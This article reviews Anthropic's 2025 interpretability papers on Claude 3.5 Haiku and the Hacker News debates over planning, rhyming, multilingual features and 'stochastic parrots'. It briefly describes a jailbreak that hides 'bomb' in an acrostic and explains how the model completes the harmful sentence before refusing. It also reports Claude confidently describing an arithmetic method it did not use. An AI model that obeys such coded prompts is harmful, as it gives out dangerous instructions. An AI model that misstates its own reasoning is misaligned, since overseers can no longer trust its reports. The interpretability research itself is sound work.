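# Hacker News on Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", March 2025

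## The two papers, their method and the Hacker News threads

A large language model is a program that reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and produces new text one token at a time. Developers train it mostly through next-token prediction rather than writing its rules by hand. They adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers how the model arrives at a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the model's internal steps in terms people can follow.

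On 27 March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two long papers in this field, together with a blog post for lay readers. Users of Hacker News, a site where mostly programmers submit links and comment on them, began discussing the work the same day. They argued about whether a model that produces one token at a time can plan ahead, whether the findings refute the view that such models only predict the next word, and how far to trust the method. Chris Olah, who leads the research, answered some of them under the name colah3.

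The first paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), presents a way to trace the steps behind a single answer and tests it largely on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Its ten case studies range from rhyming and arithmetic to medical diagnosis and a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model past its safety training. The title draws an analogy with biology because training is a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms, much as the simple process of evolution produces intricate organisms. Anthropic's blog post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), covers most of the same cases in everyday words such as "think" and "plan".

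### From neurons to features

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position using many artificial neurons. Every layer reads from a list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its output to it.

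Looking at what makes each neuron respond is a poor way to study such a model, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the MLP layers. Its units are features, patterns of activity that researchers can often match to a concept such as "Texas". A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and multiplies it by learned weights. If the result passes a threshold, the feature becomes active; otherwise it stays at zero. An active feature contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one.

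The transcoder spans layers to make the results easier to read. If researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer, one concept can appear repeatedly as a chain of nearly identical features. On a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for the country to pair with Copenhagen, the layer-by-layer version produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version combined them into features at the first layer.

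The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original model's MLP outputs with few active features. The researchers penalise the squared difference between its outputs and the original ones, summed over all layers. To limit the number of active features, they add a penalty of λ · tanh(c · d · a) for each feature, where *a* is the feature's activity, *d* is the size of its output weights, and λ and *c* are constants they set. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and an error of about 11.5 percent.

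The researchers label each of these features by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. This takes judgment and can go wrong, even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. That is a good score given how much of the model was replaced, but it is too low for anyone to use the replacement model to explain a particular answer.

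So the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal activity. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns (which earlier positions the model draws on at each point) and the factors the model uses to rescale its activity at their recorded values. The corrected version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation in calculus, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

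Fixing those quantities also makes the mathematics simple, because the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. For an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t*,

influence of *s* on *t* = (activity of *s*) × w(*s*→*t*),

where w adds up all the direct routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the fixed attention. Add up everything that flows into *t* and you have its input before the threshold.

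An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, prompt tokens, error terms and candidate output tokens, and its edges are the influences between them. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nobody can interpret what they contain. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to one position rather than another, an omission that matters a great deal for some prompts.

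Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The researchers keep the nodes that carry roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry roughly 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Hundreds of nodes can still be left, so the researchers group those with similar roles by hand, and the published diagrams mostly show these groups. According to the blog post, the work takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, and Lindsey and colleagues found the result satisfying for only about a quarter of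 the prompts they tried.

A graph of the replacement model is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers force a group of features in the original model to a new value, often a negative multiple of its normal activity, and observe the effect on later features and on the answer. They fix the labels and groups before they look at the results. The way they inject a change can guarantee its direct effect on the next feature, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but many individual edges could still be misleading.

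Outsiders could not draw such graphs themselves at first. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released code to draw them for popular models whose weights anyone can download, along with a website for exploring the graphs. It announced the release in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin", which it gives a probability of 98 percent. It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

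In the graph, the researchers found features for various Texan subjects, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin, and grouped these as "Texas". Another group responds to the idea of a capital city, in several languages. A third makes the model more likely to output the names of capitals in general, and a fourth makes it more likely to output "Austin". As the two-step account predicts, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, the word "capital" activates the group that promotes capitals, and together these raise the probability of "Austin". But there is also an edge directly from Dallas to the "Austin" group. They conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

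They then intervened on the original model. When they set the Dallas features to minus two times their normal activity, the activity of the Texas and "Austin" groups fell to zero, while that of the group for capitals in general hardly changed. The model's most likely answers became Albany (34 percent) and Sacramento (33 percent), which are the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for capitals in general, the model stopped answering with a capital.

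In the more telling test, the researchers ran similar prompts about other places, noted which features took the role of "Texas" there, and put those features into the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the following results:

| Place in the other prompt | Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength of the injection | Most likely answer |
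|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The prompt mentioned Dallas every time. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain why the answer becomes Constantinople, so the model must be looking up the capital of whatever replaces "Texas". However, the last three swaps needed an injection of eight times the features' activity, perhaps because a province, a country or an empire fits less naturally in the place of an American state. An intervention that strong may put the model into a condition it never reaches by itself, so the swaps for California and Georgia are more reliable evidence.

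The blog post gives a simpler account, which mentions only the California swap and leaves out the shortcut. It concludes that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The paper supports the claim that the model combines facts, but is more cautious about ruling out memorization because the graph also contains a direct route.

Hacker News users were still arguing about the Dallas example in June 2026, when _jayhack_, in *LLMs are not the black box you were promised*, described the chain from Dallas to Austin as a kind of pseudo-symbolic inference, close to what some philosophers call higher reasoning. The discussion had 53 points and 41 comments when a copy was stored. A user called airstrike objected that "Austin" can follow "Texas" and "Dallas" without any reasoning. bryanlarsen replied that only some animals can manage a chain that long. The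 swaps show that the answer depends on the middle step, which a loose association between three words would not require. They cannot settle whether a two-step lookup should be called "reasoning", which was most of what the two users disagreed about.

### The discussions on Hacker News

Philpax submitted the main thread, item 43495617, which linked to the blog post rather than to either paper. A snapshot of that day's popular stories, *Stay Up-to-Date on the Most Popular Stories and Discussions* (2025), lists it with 418 votes, well ahead of the other nine items. An automated feed, labot (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, recorded 196 comments just after midnight UTC on 28 March. Both are early counts, not final totals.

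One early commenter who had only skimmed the paper expected it to become a classic, because engineers now had to study their own creations the way scientists study nature. This comment started a long digression on whether practice usually comes before theory. ctoth cited the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. ants_everywhere replied that the first commercial steam engines drew on earlier science, including work by an associate of Robert Boyle.

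cuttothechase dismissed the work as good storytelling, "hand wavy" and overloaded with words like "thoughts" and "mind". Olah replied that the link led to an accessible post for a non-technical audience, and that the research itself was in two technically dense papers totaling about 150 pages. Olah found it understandable that most commenters were focusing on the post. AdieuToLogic rejected this answer, arguing that Anthropic had chosen to write that Claude "thinks", so the authors should justify the word.

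Both had a point. The papers set out the equations, the error terms and the measured results of the interventions, so the charge of hand-waving does not fit them. But the post was Anthropic's own summary, and someone who read only the post could not learn that the Dallas graph contained a shortcut. Many of the objections in the main thread are to the post's wording, and only some of these also apply to the papers.

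The paper on the method had its own thread, item 43532253, but it drew little technical discussion. Of the 27 comments in a stored copy, 21 belong to a single exchange about genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by random mutation and selection. bob1029 started it by quoting the paper's description of mechanistic interpretability and arguing that evolved programs are interpretable by default, since a person can pause them and inspect their memory. radarsat1 doubted this, saying that for a problem as complex as predicting the next word of arbitrary text, evolution would more likely produce a giant heap of indecipherable instructions. esafak asked why anyone would search blindly when gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, is faster. dekhn came closest to the paper's subject by asking whether a system can be interpretable at all if the thing it models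 is too complicated for people to understand.

Nobody in that thread discussed transcoders, error terms or interventions. One comment, from ironbound, recommended an introductory video and suggested that research into the internals could help with training and alignment. The other five were about file formats. somethingsome asked for a PDF, and yorwba explained that the journal publishes only web pages and that a conversion would lose the interactive diagrams. somethingsome worried that web pages do not last. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, had welcomed the web format on the day of publication, delighted that the two papers were readable on a phone.

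## Does the model plan ahead? The dispute over the rhyming poem

Completing the Dallas sentence takes one word, so there is nothing to plan, but in a rhyming poem the last word of a line limits what can come before it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

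The model could have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there. The researchers expected the former, and Anthropic acknowledged in the blog post that they had set out to show that the model did not plan.

### What the experiment found

The attribution graph suggested instead that the model planned the rhyme. Important features behind "rabbit" were active on the newline token after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of that word at the end of the second line.

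The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature, which they had found in another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" at each token in turn, and this changed the last word only when they did it at the newline.

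The planned word also shaped the middle of the line. In a graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and called the hunger "a powerful habit".

The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after a first line about moonlight, and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" after one about a bot named Claude. One published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

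The 70 percent measures how often the model writes towards a word that researchers have inserted, not how often it picks such a word unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features in the other poems or the model had not planned.

### Carrots, rabbits and a line that does not rhyme

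aithrowawaycomm found the poem especially unconvincing. Perhaps "rabbit" was active only because the first line mentioned a carrot. The line ending in "green" did not even rhyme, so what exactly was the plan? And Anthropic had made no effort to repeat the experiment.

og_kalu replied that it does not matter why the model settled on "rabbit", only that the concept was there before the second line began. The paper has a stronger answer. "Habit" was a candidate too, and it has nothing to do with carrots. Nor would a stray association with carrots explain why suppressing "rabbit" changed the words in the middle of the line.

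og_kalu pointed out that the researchers had chosen "green" themselves, to see whether the line would adapt. aithrowawaycomm replied with a better question: why does the model still rhyme when "rabbit" is suppressed, but not when "green" is injected? og_kalu answered that suppressing one candidate leaves the first line in place, so the model picks another word that rhymes with it, whereas injecting "green" overrides the choice. This fits the graph, where the rhyme features feed several candidate words. Still, in the lines that ended in "green", no later step rejected the word for failing to rhyme, so the model writes towards its target without reliably checking that the target suits the poem.

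The complaint about a single example is fair for the blog post, which shows only the carrot couplet, but the paper has the 25 poems.

jaehong747 offered a milder version of the objection. People often mention carrots and rabbits together, "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", and a model can keep several candidate words active without any human-like strategy. Real planning, jaehong747 argued, would need a goal and a mechanism for sustaining it. rcxdude answered that features for the rhyme appear before the model has to predict the rhyming word, so its activity can't all be about the next token. vessenes saw hardly any difference between planning a line and keeping several endings in play while writing it, and suggested sampling many second lines to see which endings came up. Lindsey and colleagues had already done something similar, estimating the probability of each last word from 500 samples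 per experiment.

jaehong747's mechanism is close to the paper's own, in which "rabbit" and "habit" are active together. In a later reply, jaehong747 agreed that the probabilities of future words affect the choice of the next one, and objected mainly to language that makes models sound human. But the demand for a mechanism that sustains the goal was reasonable.

### Where the model could keep a plan

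astrange did not think there was such a mechanism. In the usual design, astrange wrote, there is "nowhere to put a plan" and no memory after the model outputs a token. kazinator made a related argument. When a model has produced 200 tokens of a 500-token answer, it has no idea what the other 300 will be, yet it has committed to the 200 and cannot take them back.

bradfox2 replied that the research shows the opposite, at least over the lengths studied: the model represents future tokens well in advance. bonoboTP explained how this fits with writing one token at a time. The internal activity behind each token is far richer than the token itself and can hold information about words that will appear much later. The last layer reduces all this to a choice of the next token.

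kazinator was right that the model never takes a token back. But it can commit to the first word of a line while already representing the last. bradfox2's qualification matters as well, because the second line of the couplet is only seven words long. The experiment says nothing about whether a model knows how a 500-token answer will end.

bonoboTP still thought the process wasteful. Like the hero of the film *Memento*, who keeps losing his memory, the model seemed to wake up at every word and work out afresh what it was supposed to be writing. Why not pass some of the internal activity forward along with the words? Olah answered that transformers already do this, through attention.

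At each attention layer, every token position produces a key and a value from its current activity. A later position produces a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and draws most on the values whose keys match best. Earlier positions receive no information from later ones, so the model's computation at the newline stays the same as the line grows, and each new word can use it. For the same reason, companies can store the computation for a prompt and reuse it, which Olah mentioned as a way to cut costs.

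dev_throwaway objected that storing this activity only saves time, since the model could recompute it from the text and get the same result. That is true, but the recomputation would bring back the "rabbit" features at the newline too.

Anthropic's graphs do not show why later words read the newline. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the components that do this in Gemma2 9B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They found two attention heads, units that each perform their own lookup. Throughout the second line, these heads read the newline and the last word of the first line. The researchers first changed the planned rhyme at the newline. Then they left the newline alone and copied only the altered activity of these two heads into the model. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect on the model's preference between two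 continuations, so attention does carry the plan, at least in this model.

gwd concluded that the model sometimes thinks ahead and sometimes clearly does not, citing the jailbreak in the blog post. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". In gwd's reading, the model starts to write "To make a" without registering anything wrong, and recognises the danger only once it has written "bomb". According to Anthropic, features that promote grammar and consistency then push it to finish the sentence before it refuses. This is compatible with planning in the poem, because the first line gives the model the rhyme it needs, whereas the coded prompt hides its subject until the model has spelled it out.

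### What counts as planning

Olah's simplest example of planning was how Claude answers the question "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" Claude says "An astronomer", and to choose "An" over "A", it has to anticipate a word that starts with a vowel. Olah called this planning on a very small scale and said he had seen an attribution graph in which an "astronomer" feature drives "an". Anthropic had not published that graph, so Hacker News users could not check this.

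lsy thought that "planning" made too much of this. The prompt already activates "astronomer", which is correlated with "an", so "an" becomes more likely. On this view the model hardly does more than if someone had asked which article goes with "astronomer", and readers who hear "planning" will imagine higher-order reasoning. born1989 wondered whether "an astronomer" might simply count as one word.

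Hanna and Ameisen (2026) later tested both ideas in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave models from the open-weight Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest models always continued with "a". Of the models they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reliably chose "an" before "accountant". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely.

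To test whether this was just a direct link between two words, Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". They found the same pattern when the model has to choose "is" before the number 1, and "is 1" is clearly not a single word. lsy's description in terms of activations is accurate but incomplete, because calling the words "correlated" leaves out the internal structure of the link between them.

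Other users defined "planning" more strictly. cgdl understood it as some form of search, ideally with backtracking, which the architecture doesn't allow while a model is writing. miraculixx took it to mean reasoning with intent, cited the Cambridge Dictionary, and complained that the paper never defines the term.

In reply to cgdl, Olah turned to the poem and described its mechanism in four parts:

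- The model generates candidates for the last word from the rhyme and the meaning, which Olah compared to a forward search.
- It represents these candidates abstractly, with general features for the words rather than features only for saying them.
- It holds several competing candidates at once.
- It works backwards from them and writes towards them.

Olah had asked a wide range of colleagues, some at other institutions, and most agreed that "planning" was the natural word. But he was "pretty indifferent" to the label as long as people agreed on the mechanism, and he invited other suggestions. cgdl said the explanation made sense and proposed thinking of the process as gradually refining an abstract idea of the whole line.

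The experiment supports calling the model's behavior "planning" if the word means representing a later word early and working back from it. There is no sign of backtracking, because the model evaluates candidates in parallel and never revises what it has written. Suppressing and injecting features can show what causes a word, but not whether anything in the model amounts to an intention. miraculixx and Olah could therefore agree about every feature in the graph and still disagree about whether to call the behavior planning.

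### Do other models plan?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment, as Maar and colleagues complain. They and others have looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models, using definitions that make the question easier to test.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for planning. A feature must promote a specific later word, and suppressing that feature early must remove the word and change both the next token and at least one other token leading up to the word. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

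The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues were able to classify 24 of the 60 programming tasks that it could solve, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. One task asked for the *n*-th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. When the model wrote the formula's first bracket, features for the later "2" were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model dropped the formula and instead wrote a function that called itself and failed the tests.

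Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, disagrees about the small Gemma model. Jacopin reports replicating the planning site from Anthropic's paper in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and argues that only cross-layer transcoders reveal it, after six other methods failed. Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break up each layer's output separately, so they may have missed a plan that was there. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that no later layer corrects, which would also describe the lines ending in "green".

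Maar and colleagues did not use transcoders. They took the average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted it from the average for another rhyme, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at a single token. They tried this on 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In most of them, the steered second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as an unsteered second line rhymed with the first. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

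To check whether models build a line towards its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. When they had steered a line towards a new rhyme, the model filled in that rhyme about as often as it restored the original one in unsteered lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

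Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious. They separate forward planning, where an early representation of a word causes the model to write it later, from backward planning, where the representation also causes the words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so "is" doesn't prepare for the answer. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while they normally rhyme about 60 percent of the time. But the rest of the new line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line had. Qwen-3 mostly seems to look back for the rhyme near the end of the second line.

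The two studies disagree about whether a model prepares for a rhyme that researchers have changed, perhaps because they measured preparation differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second could hint at the rhyme, and even slight preparation would show. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which may have hidden a small difference between the lines. Ameisen also co-wrote Anthropic's original papers, so the more cautious result does not come from opponents of that work.

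Haiku's use of the newline may be unusual as well. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped that activity between prompts, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. The others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, kept using the last word of the first line.

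fpgaminer had argued in the main thread that models learn to plan because reinforcement learning rewards them for whole answers, and gwern asked whether models without that training would therefore not plan. Maar and colleagues later found planning in base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, though it was stronger after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. On the tetrahedral numbers task, the base version was working towards the correct "2" and a wrong minus sign at the same time. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the right formula.

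## Did the findings refute the "stochastic parrot" view?

Hacker News users cited several findings, including planning, as evidence against the idea that a language model "just" predicts the next word. Critics often put that idea more sharply by calling language models stochastic parrots. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper that makes a more specific claim than most people who use it.

### What the 2021 paper claimed

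Most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), is about the problems with building ever larger models, such as energy use, expense, biased web text and datasets too big for anyone to document. They call a model a "stochastic parrot" when explaining why people mistake its output for meaningful text. They argue that a language pairs forms, such as words, with meanings, but a model's training data contains only the forms. People who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of what the other person knows. In their view, a model's text isn't based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the model has never shared thoughts with a listener. They say that when the text seems coherent, readers are supplying the meaning themselves.

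"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". As evidence, the paper cites studies in which models had relied on spurious cues in language tests. It also urges researchers to put more effort into understanding how machines accomplish such tasks, which Anthropic's papers try to do.

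In the main thread the phrase occurs in only two comments, both from people who reject the view. One is by TeMPOraL, and the other is a one-line joke in alternating capitals. Phrases like "just predicting the next word" run through the whole discussion, and users attached four different claims to them:

| Claim | What Anthropic's papers add |
|---|---|
| Developers train the model on next-token prediction | Nothing; the researchers take this for granted |
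| The model produces one token at a time | Nothing; the researchers take this for granted too |
| The model only repeats memorised statistics | Direct evidence, from changing features and watching the answer |
| The model does not think or understand | Some evidence, but the answer depends on what the words mean |

Bender and colleagues' definition overlaps most with the claim about memorised statistics. They also deny that language models have any model of the world, which researchers can investigate, or any communicative intent, which is much harder to look for.

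### The argument over training

To train a base model, developers adjust it to make this sum as small as possible over a huge collection of texts:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position *t* and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. fpgaminer thought it "frequently poisonous" to describe today's models this way. Before the public uses a model, developers also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for whole responses. fpgaminer gave the example of a model that has just written "An astronaut". Repeating the phrase is a good bet for the next few tokens, so a base model may go on repeating it forever. A model trained on rewards for complete answers learns not to.

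drcode replied that some 90 percent of the computing power still goes into next-token prediction. anon373839 pointed out that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, is next-token prediction as well, and that this step is what makes a model usable as a chatbot.

gwern asked whether this meant that models wouldn't plan without reinforcement learning. fpgaminer said no, because the raw model probably already has the ability, and reinforcement learning strengthens and extends it. rafaelero wondered why fpgaminer had then raised the matter at all. Researchers later found planning in base models, which supports fpgaminer's more modest claim.

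Olah distinguished how a model generates text from what it is trained to do. Fine-tuning changes the training goal, but the model still writes one word at a time, which Olah thought was what the critics really had in mind. Olah replied that predicting the next word really well requires doing a lot more than predicting the next word. For example, choosing "An" rather than "A" can require anticipating "astronomer".

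absolutelastone added that a model that predicts one token at a time can represent anything that a model producing whole sequences can. This follows from the rules of probability, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

"It predicts the next token" describes many very different systems. kazinator mentioned one of the simplest, a program that counts how often short runs of words occur in a text and uses the counts to generate sentences, some good enough to fool a few people. That program fits the 2021 definition. We can't tell from Claude's training goal whether Claude fits it too, so what researchers find inside the model matters.

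### Features shared between languages

jacooper wrote that the papers had changed their outlook on language models. The arithmetic example showed that a model develops methods of its own, and the findings on languages at least partly refuted the idea that it understands nothing beyond the prompt. miraculixx replied that there were lots of claims but no evidence. Both findings do come with experiments, though, and these are worth going through.

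Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the graphs for all three prompts, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, while other features represent the language and help produce the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs, so the computations differ more than the simplified diagrams show.

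The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, again from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change only the language of the answer. The synonym swap required setting the features to six times their normal activity, which the researchers call unnatural.

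A memorised English phrase cannot explain why features from an English prompt produce the right Chinese word. The words for "small" in the two languages look nothing alike, so the model must be using something more abstract than word forms. Bender and colleagues could still object that the model learned this abstraction from text alone and that nothing connects it to actual small things, an objection the experiment doesn't address.

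To measure how often features are shared between languages, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics, with translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either, then compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly specific to each language. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. trhway took this to confirm that larger models generalise better instead of using their extra parameters to memorise.

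The blog post suggests that Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought'", and TimorousBestie objected that this begs the question. The post also leaves out the paper's finding that English is the default, which complicates this idea. The shared features for largeness often push more strongly towards the English word than towards its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

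It also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. SkyBelow had tried to test this by asking a model in English about the plot of a Japanese game that had no simultaneous English release. The model did not know the answer, and SkyBelow did not know enough Japanese to check whether it would have known in Japanese.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has two main paths, which together give 95. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding numbers near 36 and 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, with a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 leading to one for sums that end in 5.

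Memorisation is part of this, because the last digit comes from what amounts to a table of one-digit sums. But the model also uses the table where no sum is written. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. If the model had only remembered the reference, changing an addition feature should not have produced a wrong year ending in 8, the last digit of 9 plus 9.

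The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. They traced how it computed 95 in this conversation too, and found the same two paths as before. In their explanation, the model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, and separately learns to do arithmetic through whatever methods work in training.

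One user's main takeaway was that models cannot tell how they really work, and therefore lack self-consciousness, fail the test of "cogito ergo sum", and are unlikely to bring about an AI singularity. Philpax asked in response, "Do you know how you work?" og_kalu likewise replied that people cannot tell how they work, and that nearly everything we know about the brain comes from centuries of experiment.

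The replies answer the inference about consciousness well. A person can recognise a face without being able to say how, and nobody concludes that the person isn't conscious. The replies are weaker on the practical problem that the model confidently described a method it had not used. That description is also the closest thing to parroting in the example, because it repeats what people usually say about addition and shows no sign of being based on the model's own workings. jasonjmcghee hoped Anthropic would train the model on its own traced features so that it could learn to describe its reasoning accurately.

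### The "habogink" test

matthiaspr found both examples compelling against what they called the "just next-token prediction" camp, and proposed a test that anyone could run. To "habogink" something means to perform the action typical of its main function, but in reverse. What does it mean to habogink a hammer? A sensible answer, such as pulling out a nail, would suggest that the model was manipulating concepts.

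ANighRaisin tried it on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, which gave exactly that answer in 0.8 seconds. matthiaspr considered this a success, but Sharlin thought the test was too easy to reveal much. Without the invented verb, the question only asks for the opposite of driving in a nail. paraschopra suggested induction heads as a mechanism. These are attention heads that can copy a new name from earlier in the prompt and treat it somewhat like a variable.

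matthiaspr then removed the worked example from the prompt and tried harder cases. ChatGPT and DeepSeek sensibly turned photosynthesis into respiration. Asked to habogink justice, they mostly just produced "unfairness", and only objected that the concept was too abstract after matthiaspr had told them they could.

Since "habogink" was a new word, the model can't have memorised the answer as a sentence. But Sharlin is right that this is a low bar, and a correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. The experiments on languages and addition are better evidence because the researchers changed a particular step and predicted how this would affect the answer.

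### Sampling and stored strategies

miraculixx was unconvinced by any of this and insisted that a model only samples from a probability distribution over tokens. In miraculixx's view, everything beyond that is speculation, and any intelligence people find in the model is their own. miraculixx concluded that a model uses the same process whether its answer is correct or hallucinated (made up).

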